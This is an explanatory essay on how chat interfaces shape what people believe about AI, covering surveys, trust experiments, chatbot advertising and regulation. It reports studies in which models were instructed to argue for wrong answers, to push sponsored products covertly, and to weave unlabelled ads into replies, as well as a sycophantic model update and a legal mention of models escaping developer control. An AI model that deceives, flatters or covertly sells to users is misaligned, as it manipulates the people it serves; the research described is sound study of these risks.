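If the prosecutors are right about Nate, its customers thought software was doing work that people did by hand. In August 2025, 6% of American adults made the opposite mistake about chatbots, thinking that a person in the background writes each answer. Surveys can measure how common such beliefs are, but finding out whether the chat format causes them requires experiments.

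### What people think a chatbot is doing

The 6% figure comes from a poll of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. They weighted the sample to match the American population and published the full dataset. The margin of error is 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post analysing the data, reports the answers to a question about what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt.

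| Answer | Share of adults | How accurate it is |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | The model stores no list of answers, though many products search the web before replying |
| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% | Right about how the model writes, but leaves out searches, tools and safety checks |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | True of many older customer-service bots |
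| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% | False for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |

That 28% is only slightly better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Respondents did better on simpler questions. For example, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, and 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of existing text. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for the systems to follow when writing.

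People who mistakenly think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database have less reason to check them, since they would expect the answers to be as reliable as the database. The poll also found that only 51% knew that "hallucination", when applied to AI, means the system makes things up. That question partly tests vocabulary, since people can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it.

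These results don't fit well with the claim that chat makes people imagine a single conversation partner. The most popular answer describes something like a search engine, and hardly anyone chose the human writer. Regular users gave nearly the same answers as everyone else, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database. If using a chat window taught people to think of AI as a database, regular users should choose that answer more often. They may differ from other people in age or education, which could mask an effect, but the simpler explanation is that people got the idea from years of using search engines.

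People talk about chatbots differently while using them. For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed adults in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. They shared their screens and described what they were doing. Many said that a chatbot "knows", "understands" or "thinks". For some this was just a convenient way of speaking. Others seemed to draw conclusions from it, assuming that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer must match them. One American said there was no need to check the sources because "you can always double check if you want to".

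An Indian interviewee, by contrast, called chatbots "nothing but a library". Both the library and the well-read assistant are pictures that encourage people to trust a summary they haven't checked. People may also switch between the two without noticing, so a poll that allows one answer per person could miss part of what they believe. When interviewees did check an answer, they most often compared it with a second chatbot's, even though models can share errors. CNTI gives no percentages, because a small set of interviews can't show how common these habits are.

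Questionnaires can also mislead because people don't predict their own behaviour well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those who were given the task did so. More than 21% used it to work out what day it will be in two days if today is Monday.

### Treating a program as someone

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. The classic case in computing is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described at MIT in 1966. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the user's words according to a rule, so that "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going without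 seeming to know anything about the world.

People confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's rule-based program that played a therapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. ELIZA is useful evidence about format because it had almost no abilities that could have impressed anyone. Something about the exchange of turns or the therapist's role must have produced the reaction. But Weizenbaum's account is anecdotal, and he didn't try the same rules in a program that wasn't conversational.

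*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes experiments in several countries that varied a chatbot's human-like features while keeping the conversation. People who talked to a more human-like chatbot sent slightly more messages (a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation). Trust did not rise everywhere, but an exploratory analysis found that Brazilian participants trusted the human-like version more and were more inclined to see it as a friend. In one of the studies, 76% of participants said they would like a system more human-like than the one they had just used, so a provider that follows its customers' wishes will probably make its chatbots more human-like.

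These results make the chat format look less like a single cause. A provider could keep the message box but drop the friendly manner, or give a search page a chatty manner.

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) offers a partial check on Orlowski's suggestion that scrolling text makes people imagine someone typing. The researchers asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or a business text with an AI tool. When participants clicked a button, a prewritten continuation appeared at one of three speeds, backwards, or in random order. The slow speed was about 160 words a minute, slightly faster than human typing. The medium speed was 600, and the fast speed was 6,000, close to the real output speed of GPT-4o mini.

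Participants found the slow and medium text more human-like than the fast text, so Orlowski is partly right. But a model that writes as fast as GPT-4o mini would lose some of this effect unless the provider slowed the display down. Speed and order also affected how highly people rated the writing, even though the researchers had assigned the texts at random. This effect was small and explained about 2% of the variation in quality ratings once other factors were removed.

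One participant wrote that slow text gives "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so makes the answer seem likely to be accurate. In the experiment, this belief about scale was false because the computer was only displaying stored text. In a real service, slow text may come from a large model or a busy server, and the user can't tell which.

### The same text in different windows

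*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of presentation on belief more directly. In two experiments with 1,222 people in total, three groups received identically worded short answers to questions about topics such as appendicitis and the Titanic. One group read the answers on what looked like a Wikipedia page, another watched a screen recording of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched a video in which Amazon's Alexa spoke them aloud.

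Half of the answers contained errors, some of which readers could spot without knowing the subject. For instance, the advice on meeting a wolf was to make loud noises to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

Together, the two conversational versions received higher ratings than the encyclopedia page. Presentation accounted for about 11% of the remaining variation in ratings in the first experiment and 3% in the second. People also distinguished accurate from inaccurate answers less well when they heard Alexa than when they read the page. The evidence for the same effect with ChatGPT is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, since it was significant in the second experiment (*p* = 0.029) but not in the first (*p* = 0.21). Removing the brand names made no difference.

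Participants also felt more strongly that they were interacting with an intelligent being when they watched ChatGPT than when they read the encyclopedia (3.7 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment). That feeling might explain the higher ratings, but errors might also have been harder to spot in both conversational versions. Speech can't be reread, and text that is still appearing is harder to reread than a static page, whether or not it is part of a conversation.

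An earlier experiment avoided this problem and found no effect. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people still images of short texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or with no interface around them. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups, and ratings of competence, clarity and engagement did not differ significantly either. But the texts contained no major mistakes, so the study could not test whether a chat window makes mistakes harder to notice. Both teams recruited participants in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and people may read a chat window differently now.

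*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 405 people in Poland saw still images of four health claims presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two of the claims were false: that urine therapy works, and that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

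| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no significant difference to the ratings of true claims, which agrees with Huschens and colleagues. But the gap between the ratings of true and false claims was only about half as large in the chat window as in the article. Moving text can't explain this, so it is better evidence than Anderl and colleagues had that something about a chat window makes errors more believable.

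The AI is probably not the cause, since the false claims did even better in the forum, where the apparent authors were people. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that conversational formats may encourage less careful reading. But conversation wasn't the only difference between the formats. The forum post carried a username that hinted at health expertise, and the article came with a photograph and sharing buttons. The researchers also used only two false claims, and excluded 49 people who couldn't correctly say which format they had seen. Those people had presumably paid little attention to the format, so the effect may be smaller among ordinary readers.

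People seem to trust a text less when it is labelled as AI-generated. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans identical answers, presented as either AI-generated or ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the AI version less and were less willing to share it. Adding links raised their trust in it, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones, which fits CNTI's interviews. The AI answers were summaries on a search page, so the experiment did not test the effect of the chat format.

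These findings are consistent if people distrust AI in general but believe the particular answer in front of them. In a poll reported by Fortune (2024), only 8% of Americans thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts. Participants in Anderl and colleagues' experiments also said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, although they had just rated the conversational versions higher. A regulator who relies on polls about trust in AI could therefore conclude that the public is already cautious, when the same people may accept most of the answers they read.

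### When people can answer back

In all these experiments people judged finished text. In a real chat they can raise an objection, and the model can reply to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser in a messaging window. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, with a system prompt instructing it to argue for a particular answer whether or not that answer was right.

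The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test of the model's persuasiveness. The last question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation, 42% of participants agreed with the model, compared with 17% of another group who saw only a line stating that the wrong answer was correct.

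The gap of 25 percentage points may not be due to the conversational format, because the one-line hint also gave no reasons. A written paragraph containing the model's best arguments might have worked as well as the conversation, but no group in the experiment read one. In the fourth experiment, people took advice through conversation from either the model or another participant. The model persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. Both groups had a conversation, so this difference must come from what the advisers wrote or from what people assumed about them.

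Experience helped participants judge how far to trust a model only when they found out whether its advice had been right. With that feedback, in the third experiment, a model that had been right four times in a row persuaded 67% of people, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Most chatbot users don't get such evidence promptly, if at all, because they tend to ask about things they don't already know.

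Jones and colleagues also asked participants whether the adviser was following instructions, which chat windows usually hide. In the first experiment, participants who had worked with a consistently wrong model, and had seen the correct answers, rated two explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 5.7 to the explanation that the adviser had made errors and 5.9 to the explanation that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. The real cause was the system prompt. Participants knew something was wrong but couldn't tell whether the adviser was ignorant or following instructions. Everyone in that experiment used chat, so it doesn't show that another interface would have made the instructions easier to detect.

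Some evidence suggests that conversation can help people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) reported the finding in the title of their paper, *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. The results of Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, were less encouraging. They watched 22 people research health questions with web search and a chatbot in one interface. They found misplaced trust in both, particularly the chatbot, and some participants became more confident in a wrong answer. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence of how this happens than of how often.

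Conversation can make an omission more obvious. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people considered whether to eat at a restaurant after learning about it from a conversation or a Yelp listing. When the restaurant's inspection grade was left out, they were more likely to mention the missing grade after the conversation, and more likely still if they had heard a pause. Listeners probably expect a speaker to mention what matters, so they notice when the speaker doesn't. But they have to know that the information exists, as diners do with inspection grades, and a chatbot user may never have heard of system prompts.

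Apart from the question about instructions, the experiments that varied the format measured credibility, trust or persuasion, not beliefs about scale. Someone can accept a false claim about blood pressure and still know that millions of other people use the same model. So none of these experiments links chat to misjudgments of scale.

### ChatGPT's launch in 2022

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 comes closer to a real-world test of the interface's effect, because the interface was newer than the technology behind it. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers since 2020, and in January 2022 it made versions tuned to follow instructions the default in its API. Anyone with an account could also try them on a web page called the Playground, by typing text for the model to continue. ChatGPT used a further-tuned model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early in 2022. Few people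 outside the field had paid attention to these models before ChatGPT. Anderl and colleagues note that ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch.

Public attention followed the release of ChatGPT, although the underlying ability had changed much less. This is good evidence that people judge what AI can do by what they can easily try, but weaker evidence about the effect of the chat format, because OpenAI changed several things at once. ChatGPT was free, it needed no knowledge of programming, and OpenAI had trained it specifically for dialogue. Meta had released a free public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in the United States in August 2022, and it attracted far less interest. A chat window was therefore not enough without a model that gave useful answers.

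The chat format has also corrected a false belief about what AI can do, at least for a while. Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, most people did not know that a computer could write a passable essay on request, and the chat window showed them that it could.

### Underrating what exists

A chat window may now produce the opposite error, because the most capable systems no longer work in the way most people see. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 of its AI agents had found in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The mathematician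 Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

If every agent ran for the whole 88 hours, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. Someone using ChatGPT for free gets a smaller model for a few seconds at a time. If it gives them the wrong opening hours for a museum, they may reasonably conclude that AI is unreliable. They may also conclude, with less reason, that AI could not solve a famous problem in mathematics, but the mistake is very little evidence of what thousands of agents can do when a computer can check their work.

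The survey answer scored as correct may even encourage this mistake. A system that is "guessing what words should come next" sounds incapable of proving a theorem. The phrase describes how a model produces text but not how good the result can be, so people can answer correctly and still badly underrate the technology.

Paying for a better plan closes only part of the gap, because companies have stronger models they have not released. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. No customer could have discovered this ability from a chat window. An official who wants to know what AI can do to a bank's security would learn little from even careful testing of the public product.

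What free users see of AI systems depends mostly on what companies charge for computation and which models they release. The chat format is probably not the main reason they see so little. If OpenAI replaced its chat window with a search box and kept the same small model behind it, free users would see no more of the 10,000 agents. Chat may still make the gap between a small model and a much stronger one harder to notice, because both reply in the same kind of box and in equally fluent prose.

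People may also overrate AI on easy tasks while underrating it on hard ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, which can be just as quick to do by hand. To test for both errors, researchers could ask people which tasks an AI system would complete, from naming a synonym to proving a theorem, and then run the tasks on a free chatbot and on the strongest system available. If they first showed half of the respondents a chat window and the other half a log of agents at work, they could also measure how much the format affects the predictions. They would have to publish quickly, before newer systems made the results out of date. In the August 2025 poll, 42% of adults had never used a chatbot, and others may still judge AI by one they tried years ago.

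## What providers gain from a simple chat window

The companies that run both free chatbots and much stronger systems could correct the public's picture of AI more easily than anyone else. Some critics suspect that they would rather not, which could mean three things. A provider may hide the scale of its systems on purpose. It may benefit from that scale being hidden, whether or not anyone planned it. Or the hiding may be a by-product of making software easy to use.

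The claims that a provider intended to hide its system's scale, that it benefits from doing so, and that the hiding is a by-product of simple design need different evidence. A critic who alleges intent needs a document, or a decision that makes sense only if the company wanted people not to know. Money saved or earned is enough to show benefit. The by-product explanation holds if a designer with nothing to hide would have made the same window. All three claims can be true of one product, and a company may also discover a benefit years later and leave the design alone.

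### Ease of use and wide access

Ordinary professional standards explain much of why chat windows are so bare. *Interfacing Chat GPT*, by Dighton, describes a 2023 review in which Athul Anil checked ChatGPT against a standard list of usability principles. Anil found one minor problem, with minimalism, and recommended removing even more interactive elements. Such lists help reviewers find whatever gets in the way of a user's task. A missing model name doesn't, so a reviewer has no reason to count it as a fault. Dighton reasonably asks whom such a nearly flawless design is for, but Anil's advice shows that a designer can arrive at an empty window without wishing to deceive.

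Cybernetic Forests' 2023 essay *Interface as Stage, AI as Theater* argues that chat windows hide the system behind them on purpose. It compares the chat window to a stage, where the audience sees the actors but not the crew. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, continued whatever text people gave it and offered nowhere to type a request. The essay argues that the chat window made this text prediction look like a conversation, and that this is arguably a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people into doing things they did not intend. It also calls the pauses in ChatGPT's replies an intentional trick to suggest contemplation.

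The essay offers no evidence about what the designers intended, and the pauses need not be deliberate, since a model takes time to produce each token. The essay also acknowledges that familiar metaphors help people navigate an unfamiliar technology. It was easier to see what GPT-2 was doing, but few people would have known how to use it. A company that wanted only to reach as many people as possible would probably have chosen a similar chat window.

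### Cheaper models and trade secrets

OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. That October, a reported 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 4%, subscribed to its Plus or Pro plan. With so many people paying little or nothing, small savings on each reply add up, and the chat window looks the same when a cheaper model replaces a more expensive one. OpenAI made such a change in December 2025, when it stopped automatically routing free users' harder questions to reasoning models.

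Providers clearly benefit from a simple chat window, but the evidence that they deliberately hide information from users is weak. Few free users had been choosing reasoning models themselves, and OpenAI's help pages list which models each plan gets. Anthropic's decision to weaken some Claude Fable 5 answers without telling the recipients is better evidence. The restriction affected so little traffic that saving money was very unlikely to be the reason.

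Providers admit that they hide their models' full reasoning to keep it from rivals. That reason is real, but it is weaker for system prompts and model names. xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts for their own chat products and still compete, so keeping such prompts secret is a choice. The name of the model that wrote a reply would also be of little use to a rival.

### Who takes the blame for errors

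Dighton argues that the faint line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" distances OpenAI from the accuracy of the answers it keeps supplying. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General cites two lawyers who were fined after relying on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers paid the fines rather than OpenAI, with the California lawyer fined $10,000 and the New York lawyer $5,000.

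Providers may show the warning simply because it is true. Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, and a chatbot with no warning would be worse. The warning also has not prevented lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that it falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

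Written instructions can be better evidence of motive than a layout, because somebody had to decide what to put in them. On 19 October 2026, WIRED reported on hidden instructions about privacy rights, regulators and legal remedies that Meta had given a WhatsApp help chatbot. People who ask a company's chatbot how to complain about that company are relying on the company that would have to answer the complaint, and they cannot see its instructions to the chatbot. A company can have a good reason for such instructions, since a model that improvises legal advice may name the wrong authority or misstate a deadline. Call-centre staff work from scripts for the same reason. Checking whether the chatbot still tells people which regulator can help them and how to reach it would help distinguish caution from concealment.

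### Targets for users, and for their time

OpenAI missed its internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and was struggling with subscriber cancellations. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

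This is good evidence that OpenAI counts and pursues returning users, but its target is for weekly users, not time spent. Someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot every night. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* states, "We don't optimize for time spent." The company can pursue a billion users and still keep that promise, since people also return to a product because it is useful.

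State prosecutors in Florida allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act like a friend so that people, particularly teenagers, would use it more. To support this claim, they rely on outside researchers, campaign groups and press articles, and quote no internal OpenAI document about engagement. Some of their examples come from unnamed chatbots. The states that filed the eight suits in October also treat flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. As Bernard and Hendrix point out, those suits share lawyers and much of their text, so their agreement adds little support for the claim.

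OpenAI trained the flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings. The update shows how a model can come to please people even if the company has no target for engagement and no one there wants users to become dependent.

Better evidence may come from a multistate investigation of OpenAI. In June 2026 New York's attorney general, acting for a coalition of states, subpoenaed the company for documents on subjects including advertising, engagement and retention, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Those documents should include any internal targets OpenAI had.

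### How an advertisement reaches a chat

ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below replies to adults on the Free and Go plans, and OpenAI says it keeps them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages and lose some features.

Choosing an ad takes several steps, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes:

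1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look for matching ads.
2. A language model, separate from the one that answers the user, reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that break the rules, have used up their budget or duplicate one another.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
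5. A last check blocks unsuitable ads and those that arrive too late, and another model writes a neutral introduction.

Advertisers can describe the conversations they want to appear beside, but they cannot buy a place in a particular one. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a page for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't give its formula. In the usual form of such an auction, the highest product of bid and relevance wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead:

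price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) ÷ winner's relevance

If a hotel chain bids $5 and scores 0.4 for relevance, while a tent maker bids $3 and scores 0.8, the tent maker wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50. A more relevant ad can therefore beat a higher bid, which helps users as well as OpenAI. This also means the company earns more when its software identifies more accurately what people are talking about. If personalisation is on, the software may also use past chats and stored memories.

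OpenAI labels each ad and separates it from the reply. The model that writes the replies can't see an ad unless the user chooses to share it, and the company says that advertisers cannot influence the replies. Outsiders can't confirm this directly, but they could put the same questions many times to free accounts with ads and free accounts that have switched them off, then compare the answers. This would be a fairer test than comparing free and paid plans, which would not settle the question because the plans use different models.

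Advertisers also cannot see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and OpenAI has no plans to report results prompt by prompt, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Hiding these queries protects users too, since a list of them could reveal what people had been discussing.

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, and by 31 August it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of the company's more than one billion weekly users, and about 5% of its 2025 revenue. OpenAI says the money helps keep a free version available, which is probably true. But any reply to a free user can now carry an ad, and some advertisers pay by the view, so longer conversations with free users can earn OpenAI money where before they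 only cost it money.

Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. These ads are concentrated in clothing and electronics, according to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026). Microsoft was showing ads in Bing's chatbot by 2024. Claude remained ad-free when ChatGPT began showing ads, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*.

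### When the adviser has something to sell

On a page of links, paid and unpaid results appear side by side. Readers can scroll past the ads, block them or learn where they usually appear. Even so, *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) cites research in which most people did not recognise ads written to look like ordinary content and could not reliably tell paid search results from unpaid ones.

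A chatbot that recommends products writes the descriptions of all of them, including the unsponsored ones. It can leave some out, describe others with little enthusiasm, and tailor its pitch to a customer who has just mentioned a tight budget or a bad back. Two experiments show that this is hard to notice.

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a chatbot built to look like ChatGPT. The chatbot inferred each user's interests and personality from their messages, picked a product related to the topic, and worked it into the answer. The 179 participants used a version without ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one with ads and a disclosure in the corner of the screen. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People rated answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without any. Once they learned about the ads, they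 called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared chat with search. In the study, 2,012 American readers of e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who had noticed nothing as zero.

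| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to sell. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness matters much more than the format, and their results support this. But no group read equally persuasive descriptions on an ordinary web page, so the experiment can't show whether conversation made the sales talk more effective.

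Sales were most closely linked to what the models wrote about the unsponsored books, which they described with warnings or in a flat sentence or two. A "Sponsored" label on the promoted book doesn't reveal this treatment of the others. That may be why the labels made so little difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The fall of 5.7 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 7, so the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

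Persuasion did not obviously leave people worse off. When offered a dollar in exchange for the book, participants in all five groups kept their choice about equally often. After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who wanted to keep the book fell by about 5 percentage points among those whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by 1 point in the search group. A bad e-book wastes little money or time. A model that steered people towards an expensive loan could do more damage, but nobody has tested this.

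*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models with instructions to favour sponsored products. A request of about thirty tokens from the user removed the effect of those instructions in every model, except for harmful sponsored products, which the paper singles out for policymakers. Users who trust the adviser have no reason to type the request, so this defence only helps those who know they need it.

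ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are much closer to marked links than to the salesman in these experiments. In September 2026 the company began testing a format between the two, called Sponsored Agents, which lets people who click an ad talk to an agent paid for by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users choose to open that conversation, but it has the same form as the one they just left, and they may carry their trust in ChatGPT over to the business's agent. OpenAI has also said that it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with people inside ChatGPT.

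In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is reassuring about ads in a separate box, but would be much less so about ads written into answers, because participants in Tang and colleagues' study rated those answers higher until they found out about the ads.

### Intended, useful or accidental

The evidence that providers benefit from a simple chat window is strong. They can move customers to cheaper models without changing anything on the screen, and customers rarely learn enough to object.

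The by-product explanation best fits the bare window itself. ChatGPT had its message box more than three years before it had ads, and Salvi and colleagues recall that companies now testing chat advertising once called it a "last resort". The design is therefore unlikely to have originated in a plan to hide advertising, and usability reviewers would have recommended it anyway.

Providers' intent is well documented only for particular decisions, such as weakening Fable 5's answers and withholding models' reasoning. Those decisions do not show that anyone chose the chat format to hide data centres or the number of other users. The evidence supports the critics' claim that providers benefit from the format, but not their broad claim about intent.

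How a regulator should respond depends on why a company left information out. A company that did so by accident may add the information when asked. One that profits from the omission will probably add it only under pressure from a rule or a competitor. If a company is hiding information on purpose, the regulator will need the power to inspect its records.

### Customers who can ask questions

Some customers already have enough leverage to make providers more open. Companies that buy access through an API see a token count on their bills, and businesses get ChatGPT without ads. Advertisers receive figures on views and clicks that OpenAI refreshes about every 15 minutes. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (October 2026), OpenAI also promised them better measurement and more information about where their ads appear. Large customers can take their money elsewhere. The Wall Street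 Journal linked OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, but there is no evidence that those customers left because they wanted more openness.

Investors want to know about costs, lawsuits and lost subscribers, and public companies have to describe such risks in securities filings. Competitors can turn openness into a selling point, as the provider of a chatbot without ads does. But competition can also discourage openness. OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, an order to drop less urgent work, two weeks after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's best on several measures, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). A company in that position has more reason to guard its methods and less time to explain them.

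Free users have the least leverage. They can leave easily, and a provider with a billion of them would notice if many did, but they often depend on researchers, journalists or paying customers to learn that something has changed.

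## What regulators are told about whole systems

Unlike free users, regulators can order a company to answer questions. If they still misjudge the scale of a chatbot, the chat window may have misled them, as critics say it misleads the public, or they may never have received the figures. Nobody seems to have tested what officials believe about these systems, so the laws they have written are the best available evidence.

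A lawmaker who thought of an AI system only as a conversation partner would regulate only the conversation, and some laws do only that. Others apply to a model because of how much computation was used to train it, or to a service because of how many people use it, neither of which is visible in a chat window.

### Laws about the conversation

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the Article 50 date. Providers give the notice to users and file nothing with a regulator, so officials learn nothing from it about the system's size.

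California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user. Operators must publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide and, every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to a crisis service. The office will publish the data without personal details.

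That count will be hard to interpret because operators don't have to report how many users or conversations they had. If a company reports a million referrals, the office won't know whether it had ten million users or a billion. The number could also rise because the company got better at noticing distress.

Both laws deal with what appears on the screen, as the critics would predict. But lawmakers had good reason to regulate the conversations, because SB 243 followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

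### Laws about the model

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document each model's architecture, number of parameters, and the computation and energy that went into it, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data and give technical information to businesses that build on the model. Officials must keep trade secrets in the documentation confidential.

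The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, and the Commission can add a model that is below the threshold.

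A voluntary code of practice that goes with these duties includes a form with an entry for inference, where companies that signed up record how much computation the model needs for a standard task, such as writing a set number of tokens. Calculating the total computation used for inference also requires knowing how much the model is used.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PolicyRisk. These developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe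 what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The state's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports.

The same developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets (Mayer Brown, 2025). Such risks include a contribution to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a model escaping its developer's control (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

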